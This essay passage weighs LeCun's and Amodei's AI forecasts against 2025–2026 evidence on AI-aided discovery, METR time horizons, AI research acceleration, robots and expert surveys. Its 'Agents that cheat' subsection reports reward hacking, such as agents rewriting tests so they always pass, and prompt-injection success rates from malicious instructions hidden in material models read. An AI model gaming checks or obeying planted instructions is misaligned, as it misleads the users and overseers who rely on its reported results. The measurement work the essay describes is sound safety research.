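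### Ideas that were partly known

Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini, became known in 2025 for answering a question that had taken José Penadés and his colleagues ten years. They wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry resistance to antibiotics, get into many different species of bacteria. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ за дві доби знайшов відповідь, яку вчені шукали 10 років* reports that the researchers gave the system a short description of the problem without their results. Two days later it produced five hypotheses, and the one it ranked highest matched their finding that the pieces of DNA build their own protein shells but use tails from viruses to get inside bacteria.

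The researchers had not yet published this answer, and Google assured Penadés that it had not had access to his data. But in 2023 his team had published a paper showing that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. The team had held back only the finding that the pieces can use tails from viruses that infect different species. The AI therefore had much less to work out than the comparison with ten years of work suggests, but it did put the idea together correctly, a kind of connection Patel had complained that AI did not make.

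The same system suggested existing drugs, and combinations of drugs, for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, reports that scientists tested some of these suggestions on cancer cells grown in the laboratory and found evidence for them. Experts guided the work and decided which experiments to run first. Nobody has shown that the suggestions help patients, and many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish turn out not to help patients.

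In 2025, Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, similarly proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, with the glaucoma drug ripasudil. People ran the experiments, in which the drug helped retinal cells clear away debris. FutureHouse said nobody had suggested this drug for the disease, but other scientists had already linked the disease to the enzymes the drug blocks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey that covers Robin, adds that an experiment of this kind shows whether something happened but does not test the model's explanation of why.

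Stanford University's "virtual biotech", a company made up of AI agents, has the weakest claim to novelty. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that the agents used only information from before January 2025 to propose a lung cancer treatment, an antibody that carries a toxic drug to cells with the protein B7-H3. The Stanford team considers the proposal independently validated because a drugmaker adopted the same strategy months later and US regulators then gave its drug a special designation for promising treatments. But drugmakers had been testing this kind of treatment on patients for years. One such drug, ifinatamab deruxtecan, entered trials in 2019 and received the designation in August 2025, so it is probably the drug in question. The agents may have reached the idea by reasoning, but they could also have found it in trial records. The Stanford team has not yet tested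 the system's other targets in a laboratory.

### What companies leave out

Most of these reports come from the systems' developers, who decide which results to announce. Anthropic has publicly described one of the 20 candidates in its enzyme search and has since published two more successes, on binders for scorpion toxins and on the structure of a large particle found in simple cells. Without knowing how many projects failed, readers can't work out how often Claude is right. If 100 teams tried a useless system and each had a 5% chance of a lucky result, about five would have a success to announce.

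Hakken, a model that looks for undescribed links between genes, proteins and other molecules in published papers, shows how much selection can come before an experiment. According to Inc. Russia, it produced more than 1.5 million hypotheses. Filtering reduced these to 2,804, and biologists chose three to test. Two received some support, though one effect was small and the other appeared in the cells' RNA but could not be measured in the protein. The third failed. With only three tests, the true success rate for hypotheses picked this way could be anywhere from about 10% to 99%.

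The protein campaign is more trustworthy because Anthropic named all its targets, reported the failures and had other companies do the measurements. It left out a sixteenth target, but explained that the protein had clumped together and made the results inconclusive.

### Why mathematics is ahead

AI has done nothing in laboratory science as impressive as helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Weaker models can't be the main reason, since the laboratory results come from the same companies in the same year as the mathematical ones. Restricted access may have contributed. In August 2026, Anthropic was blocking life sciences research on its most capable model, because the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon. A biologist could not design proteins with Claude Fable 5, the public model Alpöge used to find his Jacobian counterexample.

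The lack of a checker seems to matter more. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) treats everything a computer simulates as a prediction until a physical experiment returns a result. For example, Claude screened its binder designs with software that predicts binding, and nearly three-quarters of them still failed. Even so, binding is a clear goal that a laboratory can measure, which may be why Claude did so well at it. For ART, nobody yet knows which experiment would reveal what it does.

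Slow experiments make this worse. Lean rejects an invalid proof step almost immediately, but a bad experiment can waste weeks. An AI scientist therefore needs better judgment than an AI mathematician, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that it must decide for itself which hypotheses to pursue and when the evidence is good enough. In the *TasteVal* experiments, models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. That weakness would set them back far more in biology, so the models themselves would account for some of the gap.

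The cases count against LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot solve new problems, but less decisively than the proofs do. The strongest case is the binders, which came from an LLM working with other models. The rest fit reasonably well with his picture of a large memory, if that memory can combine what it holds in useful ways. Anthropic itself made a more modest claim in February 2026, suggesting that agents might matter more in the unglamorous work between discoveries, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026).

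None of this refutes Amodei's forecast for biology, which starts only once powerful AI exists. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments and directs robots or people to run them, much as a professor directs graduate students. At Anthropic's laboratory, people still run all the experiments. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London doubts that robots will soon manage the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Until they can, even a country of geniuses would have to wait for people to do those tasks.

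## Working systems: long tasks, many copies, driving and robots

Amodei's definition also requires an AI to work alone for days or weeks, run as millions of copies and control robots. Evidence that a model can do these things has to come from systems doing long or repeated work. An exam or a single discovery isn't enough, because a model can succeed once after many failures and with a lot of help.

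### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each model then attempts every task six times with the help of tools. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success p on a task that takes people a time t:

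p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and k describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A task also has to be hard to divide into smaller ones. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

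In March 2025, the month of LeCun's interview, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The newer figure comes from harder tasks, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but together they imply a 32-fold increase in 20 months.

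The exact number of hours is uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR later warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with that set of tasks.

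The speed of improvement is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever he assumed about the human times. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too high or all too low, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

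Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem with the scale, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early progress on METR's chart was therefore less impressive than it looked. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by the time of LeCun's interview, and beyond that point each doubling seems about equally hard.

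### Succeeding half the time

Few employers would keep someone who failed half of their assignments, and horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the late-2025 model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Putting both figures into METR's formula gives k ≈ 0.58, which would mean that Opus 4.5 failed about one in 28 tasks that take a person one minute. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the 80% horizon had reached 4 hours by early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require a great many very short tasks, but it expects the trend to be similar.

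Retrying failed tasks has limited benefit. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, it would complete about 50% of all tasks with one attempt each and about 67% with unlimited attempts, provided somebody can recognise the successes.

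METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and an automatic test, so they don't measure whether a model asks for clarification when a smart employee would, which Amodei's definition requires. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, describes work of the messier kind. The company estimated how often agents finished the tasks its own researchers gave them:

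| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate therefore falls below half at a few hours of work, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. Much of this gap may come from how the two organisations count time. METR's professionals start a task as a newcomer would, and Naam notes that someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. At that upper limit, a 27-hour task would take 2.7 hours, which is fairly close to OpenAI's figures.

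The gap is harder to explain at 80% success. Naam calculates that agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extending METR's chart to the newest models gives estimates of roughly 6 and 9 hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. Agents evidently still fail at many of the short tasks in real work.

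The type of work affects agents' success as much as its length does. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those for starting it, and 25% of those for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work an agent presents as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

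These results rule out LeCun's strongest statements about agents, but not a weaker one he made later. In February 2026 he told a summit in Delhi that agents "cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions", and that LLMs can't make such predictions (Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). An LLM agent that debugs a program for hours, reacting to each new error, either predicts some consequences or works without predicting them, and either case contradicts one of those claims. By June he said only that he doubted we would have "generalized reliable agentic systems" before developers built them on world models (TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*). Agents now do a lot of useful work, but they are neither general nor reliable in the way a good employee is.

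### AI research done with AI

Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive partly because AI will help build its own successors, so AI's effect on AI research matters more to his forecast than its effect on most other work. Four METR researchers worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks to measure that effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports they found that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores gave 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

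If that 80% applies to the extra speed, AI was adding about 0.7 years of progress to each year. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and even if the answer of 12 was accurate, the company as a whole could have sped up much less. If AI made 46% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go only 1.7 times as fast.

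METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that more spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR needs the company's permission to do such work at all. On the other side, Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

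The index may exaggerate AI's progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. METR also acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of that time, which is easier than moving ahead of them. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and seldom does research entirely alone.

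The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under direction. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning was still only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

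OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models had come from. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the researchers mostly credited people. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with every main idea. Some who worked on the first stage of training had developed solutions together with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another believed he was still better than agents at judging which ideas deserved attention but was not at all sure how long that would last.

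This is better evidence about problem finding than most of the trials of research ideas, because the models were among the best available and the researchers had every reason to use a good suggestion. It supports LeCun, with an exception or two. METR's November tests also support him. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, which requires deciding what is worth measuring, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

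In July, METR compared the cost of AI and human research using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to do better. GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from two older models were random noise. At the human rate, Opus 4.8's improvement would have cost about $3,750. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable but that many were unoriginal. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released much stronger models since then, so the comparison probably underrates current AI.

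### Agents that cheat

An agent working alone can also fake success through reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. For instance, it might change a program's tests so that they always pass. METR has people check suspicious runs for this before it calculates a horizon, but an ordinary customer may not notice it.

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking, a form of cheating, for AI models in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best result, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, so developers can reduce this problem without giving up capability.

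If a country of geniuses had a million copies each complete one task, even the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, would leave 8,000 false results to find. The rate in everyday work may be lower, because the scenarios tested directly for cheating.

Gray Swan also hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read. With up to 15 attacks, it succeeded against the two most resistant models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model that anyone can download, and 94.3% for one of Nvidia's models. The AI that Amodei describes can use the internet freely, so it would constantly read text written by strangers.

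### How many copies could run

DeepSeek published figures in early 2025 that allow a rough check on Amodei's millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. On average, a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips wrote about 14,800 tokens per second, shared among many users. A cluster of 200,000 chips, about the size of xAI's Colossus 1 in 2025, could hold 25,000 such servers. Together they would write

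25,000 × 14,800 = 370 million tokens per second.

A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second. If speech is a fair measure of how fast an expert works, the cluster could run this many copies:

| Speed of each copy | Tokens per second | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 3.3 | 110 million |
| 10 times as fast | 33 | 11 million |
| 100 times as fast | 330 | 1.1 million |

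The real numbers are likely to be lower. DeepSeek's model used only 37 billion parameters for each token, and if a better model needs ten times as much computation, every figure in the last column falls by a factor of ten. Models also write out long reasoning that an expert would do silently, and they have to read files and web pages as well as write. Very fast copies use hardware especially inefficiently, because a server is efficient only when it handles many users at once, and DeepSeek's users each got about 20 tokens per second. Newer chips and larger clusters raise the numbers. A cluster in 2026 could plausibly run hundreds of thousands of copies, perhaps millions, at ten times the speed of speech, so this is one of the easier parts of Amodei's definition to believe.

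Paying for them would be harder. In October, half of OpenAI's researchers each used at least $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a tenth used at least $23,000, so the average was at least $3,260. That average paid for 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time, or at least $570 per workday. At that rate, running a million agents day and night would cost more than $600 billion a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably well below its list prices, but they would have to be very far below them for anyone to afford that many agents.

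OpenAI's actual use is much smaller. Each researcher's 5.7 agent-workdays equal about two agents running around the clock. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers sometimes ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objected to an earlier figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work because OpenAI has not shown that the agents produce 3.1 times as much science.

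### Whether copies add up to a team

A million people would know different things and make different mistakes. A million copies of one model have the same parameters, so they tend to share their mistakes. Statisticians have a formula for the cost of this when many people estimate the same quantity and somebody averages their answers. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, then N estimates are worth only

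N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent experts, a hundred are worth about nine, and a million are still worth only ten. The third of METR's tasks that GPT-5 always failed is an extreme case, since another million copies of GPT-5 would presumably have failed them too. Sampling the same model repeatedly produces a lot of repetition in creative work as well, as it did when Si and colleagues used Claude to generate research ideas.

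The formula does not apply when the copies do different things. Anthropic's enzyme search needed hundreds of agents to get through all the candidates, and it made little difference that they all thought alike. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, compared single agents with teams and found a similar pattern. On financial analysis, which a team can divide into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On planning tasks in which every step depends on the one before, all the teams did 39% to 70% worse than one agent, because communicating took effort that a single agent could have put into the problem.

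These agents were weaker than those of late 2026, and the teams were very small compared with a country. Developers can make copies less alike by giving them different instructions, tools or extra training, and Amodei's definition allows for groups trained for particular jobs. Copies also have an advantage over people, because what one set of parameters learns in training is available to every copy that uses it. But nobody has shown that a million copies can cooperate on a single research project, and the evidence from small teams suggests that the number of copies poorly predicts how much they would achieve.

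### LeCun's answer to the Riemann proof

On 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge announced the proof, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant or offer specific evidence. LeCun replied some hours later, and NDTV quotes him as calling this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He objected that there was still no level-5 autonomous driving, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice and Musk had "billions of hours of training data". He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does with no prior training.

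Level 5, the top of the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, means a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. A level 4 car needs no human driver but works only in certain areas or conditions. One person who answered LeCun pointed out that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying customers. In early 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week with nobody at the wheel. It compared 127 million miles of this driving with human driving in the same areas and reported about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries.

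Waymo's cars are at level 4, so LeCun's statement is literally true. But level 5 is a very demanding standard for his comparison. A 17-year-old with 20 hours of practice has usually driven on only a few local roads and probably isn't ready to cross a mountain pass in a snowstorm. In the cities where Waymo operates, its cars are probably much safer drivers than the teenager.

LeCun had also given a good reason in 2022 not to use level 5 as a test of intelligence. ZDNet's *Meta's AI guru LeCun* quotes him as saying he thought it "entirely possible" to build such cars without common sense, though "you're going to have to engineer the hell out of it." If so, a level-5 car would not show that a machine understands the world, and the lack of such cars isn't strong evidence that machines don't, since the obstacle might be engineering, cost or regulatory approval.

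### Twenty hours or seventeen years

His argument about learning speed is better. A billion hours of driving data is 50 million times as much as 20 hours of practice. Another reply on X, "technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training", is a fair correction. At 16 waking hours a day, 17 years come to about 100,000 hours. Counting all of them reduces the gap to 10,000-fold, and the teenager spent hardly any of that time driving.

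His critics' correction also supports LeCun's theory, because they are describing the advantage he believes current AI lacks. He thinks teenagers learn to drive quickly because they have spent years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, and he wants machines to acquire the same sort of world model before they learn a particular skill. His claim that the eight-year-old has "no prior training" is true only of the specific task, because the child has had years of practice with hands and objects.

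We can't learn much about a finished system from either version of the comparison. A company has to collect the data and train the network only once, and can then copy it into every car, whereas each teenager has to start again. Amodei's definition concerns what an AI can do after training, so an AI could meet it even if it had needed 10,000 times as much experience as a person. Needing that much would matter in fields where such experience doesn't exist, since nobody has a billion hours of data about a new kind of experiment.

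### Robots

Robots have improved since LeCun told the Delhi summit that none could do what a cat can do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. A trial in a real factory is better evidence than a staged demonstration. But the robot still failed in one attempt out of 25, and packing known parts at a known place is a much narrower task than tidying a stranger's kitchen, which an eight-year-old can do.

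In 2025, Google built the first Gemini Robotics model by taking its Gemini language model, which had already learned from text and images, and training it further to produce movements. If that approach keeps working, robots may get their general knowledge from an extended LLM instead of from a new design like JEPA, which LeCun advocates.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis examined ordinary language models more directly in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It gave each model control of a simulated humanoid and ten tasks to complete. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 70%. A simulator is also easier than a real room, where motors slip and cameras get dirty.

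The model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts to move a simulated body, far too many for a system that knows nothing about how objects behave. LeCun has said that LLMs have no understanding comparable even to a baby's, but this result suggests that they have picked up some from text, pictures or practice in simulators. The result also supports his view that their physical skill lags far behind their skill with symbols, since the model failed in the other 39 attempts but completed all the games in ARC-AGI-3, though with a special set-up.

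The failures matter less for Amodei's definition than for LeCun's idea of human-level intelligence. Powerful AI needs no body, and it could meet most of the definition even if a person still had to drive the car and load the dishwasher. It does have to control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, but Amodei doesn't say how well. Sending instructions to a machine that moves liquid between tubes is a programming problem, which LLMs are good at. Handling a delicate tissue sample with a robot's fingers is much closer to what GPT-6.2 Astra often failed to do.

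Amodei's requirement about remote work may set a higher standard than he intended. A person can operate a robot or a car from another building using a camera feed and controls. If that counts as a task someone can do through a computer, powerful AI has to do it better than the most capable human operators, and a model that fails 39 times in 100 in a simulator falls far short of that. Amodei was probably thinking of work done with documents, code and messages, which does not depend on better robots.

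## Surveys and forecasts: what was expected and what happened

When LeCun gave his interview in March 2025, most AI researchers seem to have shared his doubts. That month the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, published a report by 24 experienced researchers, along with a survey of the wider AAAI community. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the survey's best-known result, that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that matches humans at nearly every mental task.

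The question covered every current approach to AI, so anyone who answered "unlikely" presumably agreed with LeCun about LLMs too. The panel's reasons also resembled his. According to The Decoder, its members thought current systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot keep learning, and have a weak grasp of cause and effect and of the physical world.

### Who answered, and what they agreed on

Only 475 people took part in the survey. Two-thirds of them worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, so the people who build the largest models were a small minority at most. About a fifth were students.

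Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the AAAI report, gives 36% for its own topic. If AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% is based on answers from between 150 and 260 people. Even with 150, chance would probably move the result by no more than about 7 percentage points. A bigger concern is that people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose that topic.

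Judging by their answers on reasoning, many of these researchers would not have accepted LeCun's explanation or his remedy. Only 44.7% agreed that reasoning involves search, a claim central to his argument that LLMs can't really reason. And 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as explicit facts and logical rules, for at least half of its methods. LeCun instead wants to replace LLMs with a different kind of neural network.

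Gary Marcus, who favours symbolic methods, made this objection in January 2026 in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*. He shares LeCun's doubts about LLMs but expects LeCun's company to fail. He argues that a world model needs explicit knowledge of time, space, causes and objects that a program can look up directly, whereas JEPA is another neural network that nobody can inspect. He adds that a fairly large team at Meta had worked on JEPA for several years with few results. The 76% therefore can't be counted as support for LeCun's kind of world model.

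Surveys show what AI researchers expect, but their forecasts about AI have a poor record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, Navier–Stokes, 21 months after the survey.

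The 76% could still be right about general intelligence despite that mistake about theorems, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. But the mistake does make a large majority of experts weak evidence on a question like this. Researchers were also less certain than LeCun. In an earlier survey in the same series, in autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. LeCun said there was "absolutely no way in hell" that human-level AI would arrive by March 2027.

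### Forecasts that have come due

Numerical forecasts are easier to judge than opinions about AGI. Todd made several forecasts as a member of LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and in October 2026 he compared them with what had happened. His comparison also covered forecasts by AI experts, the public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting political events.

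| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd, who expected more than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the average forecast: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
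| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on economic output and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

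He blames part of his error on expecting linear progress. If the best score on a test starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it will reach 32% in two years. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points every six months will predict only 10%.

Todd has a stake in the argument because he published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. "Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group of mostly people like junior AI professionals who expected human-level machines by about 2040. Their median forecasts for five tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. But they were forecasting only a year ahead, and they followed AI more closely than most superforecasters do.

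Some forecasters even expected too much of 2025. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen good arguments that models might manage eight-hour programming tasks by that August, but they fell far short. METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, so he judged that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no sudden jump. LeCun's claim of diminishing returns was still defensible in the summer of 2025, but it became much harder to defend in 2026, when the doubling time fell to about 110 days on METR's newer tasks.

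Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI, and prediction markets also gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds of being solved. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

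The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. The superforecasters' 10% scores 0.81 now that the Riemann hypothesis has been solved, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score proves little, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But nearly all the misses in Todd's review were in the same direction, which is unlikely to be bad luck.

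### How LeCun and Amodei have done

LeCun and Amodei seldom gave probabilities, so most of their statements can only be marked as met, missed, open or too vague to judge. These are the verdicts as of early December 2026.

| LeCun's statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| LLMs cannot answer simple physical questions that people rarely write about | His example of the sheet of paper failed by March 2025. The general claim is too vague, because he can always choose another question |
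| March 2025: inventing new things takes abilities "you're not going to get from LLMs" | Missed in mathematics, unless reasoning models don't count as LLMs |
| March 2025: synthetic data and hired experts will bring only slow progress | Missed on speed, though reinforcement learning deserves some of the credit |
| March 2025: people will use the new data centres even without a new design | Met so far, judging by the industry's revenue |
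| March 2025: no human-level AI within two years | Open until March 2027, and likely to be met |
| March 2025: a new design may be practical in three to five years | Open until March 2030 |
| June 2026: no country of geniuses "next year" | Open until the end of 2027 |

| Amodei's statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2023: models are close to combining what they know into discoveries, particularly in biology | Too vague, because he gave no date. The clearest discoveries came three years later, in mathematics |
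| October 2024: powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 | Too vague, because "could" allows for any outcome. It has not arrived |
| AI will write 90% of code in 2025 | Missed |
| Early 2026: about a 50% chance of a country of geniuses in one to three years | Open until early 2029 |
| Early 2026: a 90% chance within ten years | Open until 2036 |
| September 2026: a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | Open until September 2027, but "might" makes it hard to score |

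Anthropic's own forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 is firmer than Amodei's and will probably be wrong. No public system comes close to having all six properties, and only a few months remain.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the little-known site AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known forecasts by September and judged the one about code a miss. It marked one as correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The other misses were Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and an old one of Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so one success in five is not a fair measure of forecasters in general. Still, three of the misses came from heads of AI companies, which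 fits Todd's finding that such people are too optimistic.

How far off a forecast was matters as well as whether it was too early or too late. Amodei's forecast about code was wrong for 2025, but by January 2026 AI was writing much of the code at his company. The researchers who expected a Millennium problem to remain unsolved until 2054 were wrong by almost three decades. Todd's rule is that things take one to three times as long as company leaders say. Nobody has tested it on longer forecasts, but if it holds for them, even the earliest date in Amodei's October 2024 essay, which put powerful AI at least about 15 months away, could slip to the middle of 2028.

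LeCun will probably be right that LLMs won't reach human level within his two-year limit, which ends in March 2027. But that would be weak evidence for his theory, because someone who expects them to reach it in 2029 would have predicted the same. His claim about invention was a much better test, since people who believed in scaling expected the opposite, and in mathematics his claim was wrong.

LeCun took a greater risk than Amodei. If "no way in hell" means a 1% chance, LeCun's Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.0001 if he is right and 0.98 if he is wrong. Amodei's 50% forecast will score 0.25 either way.

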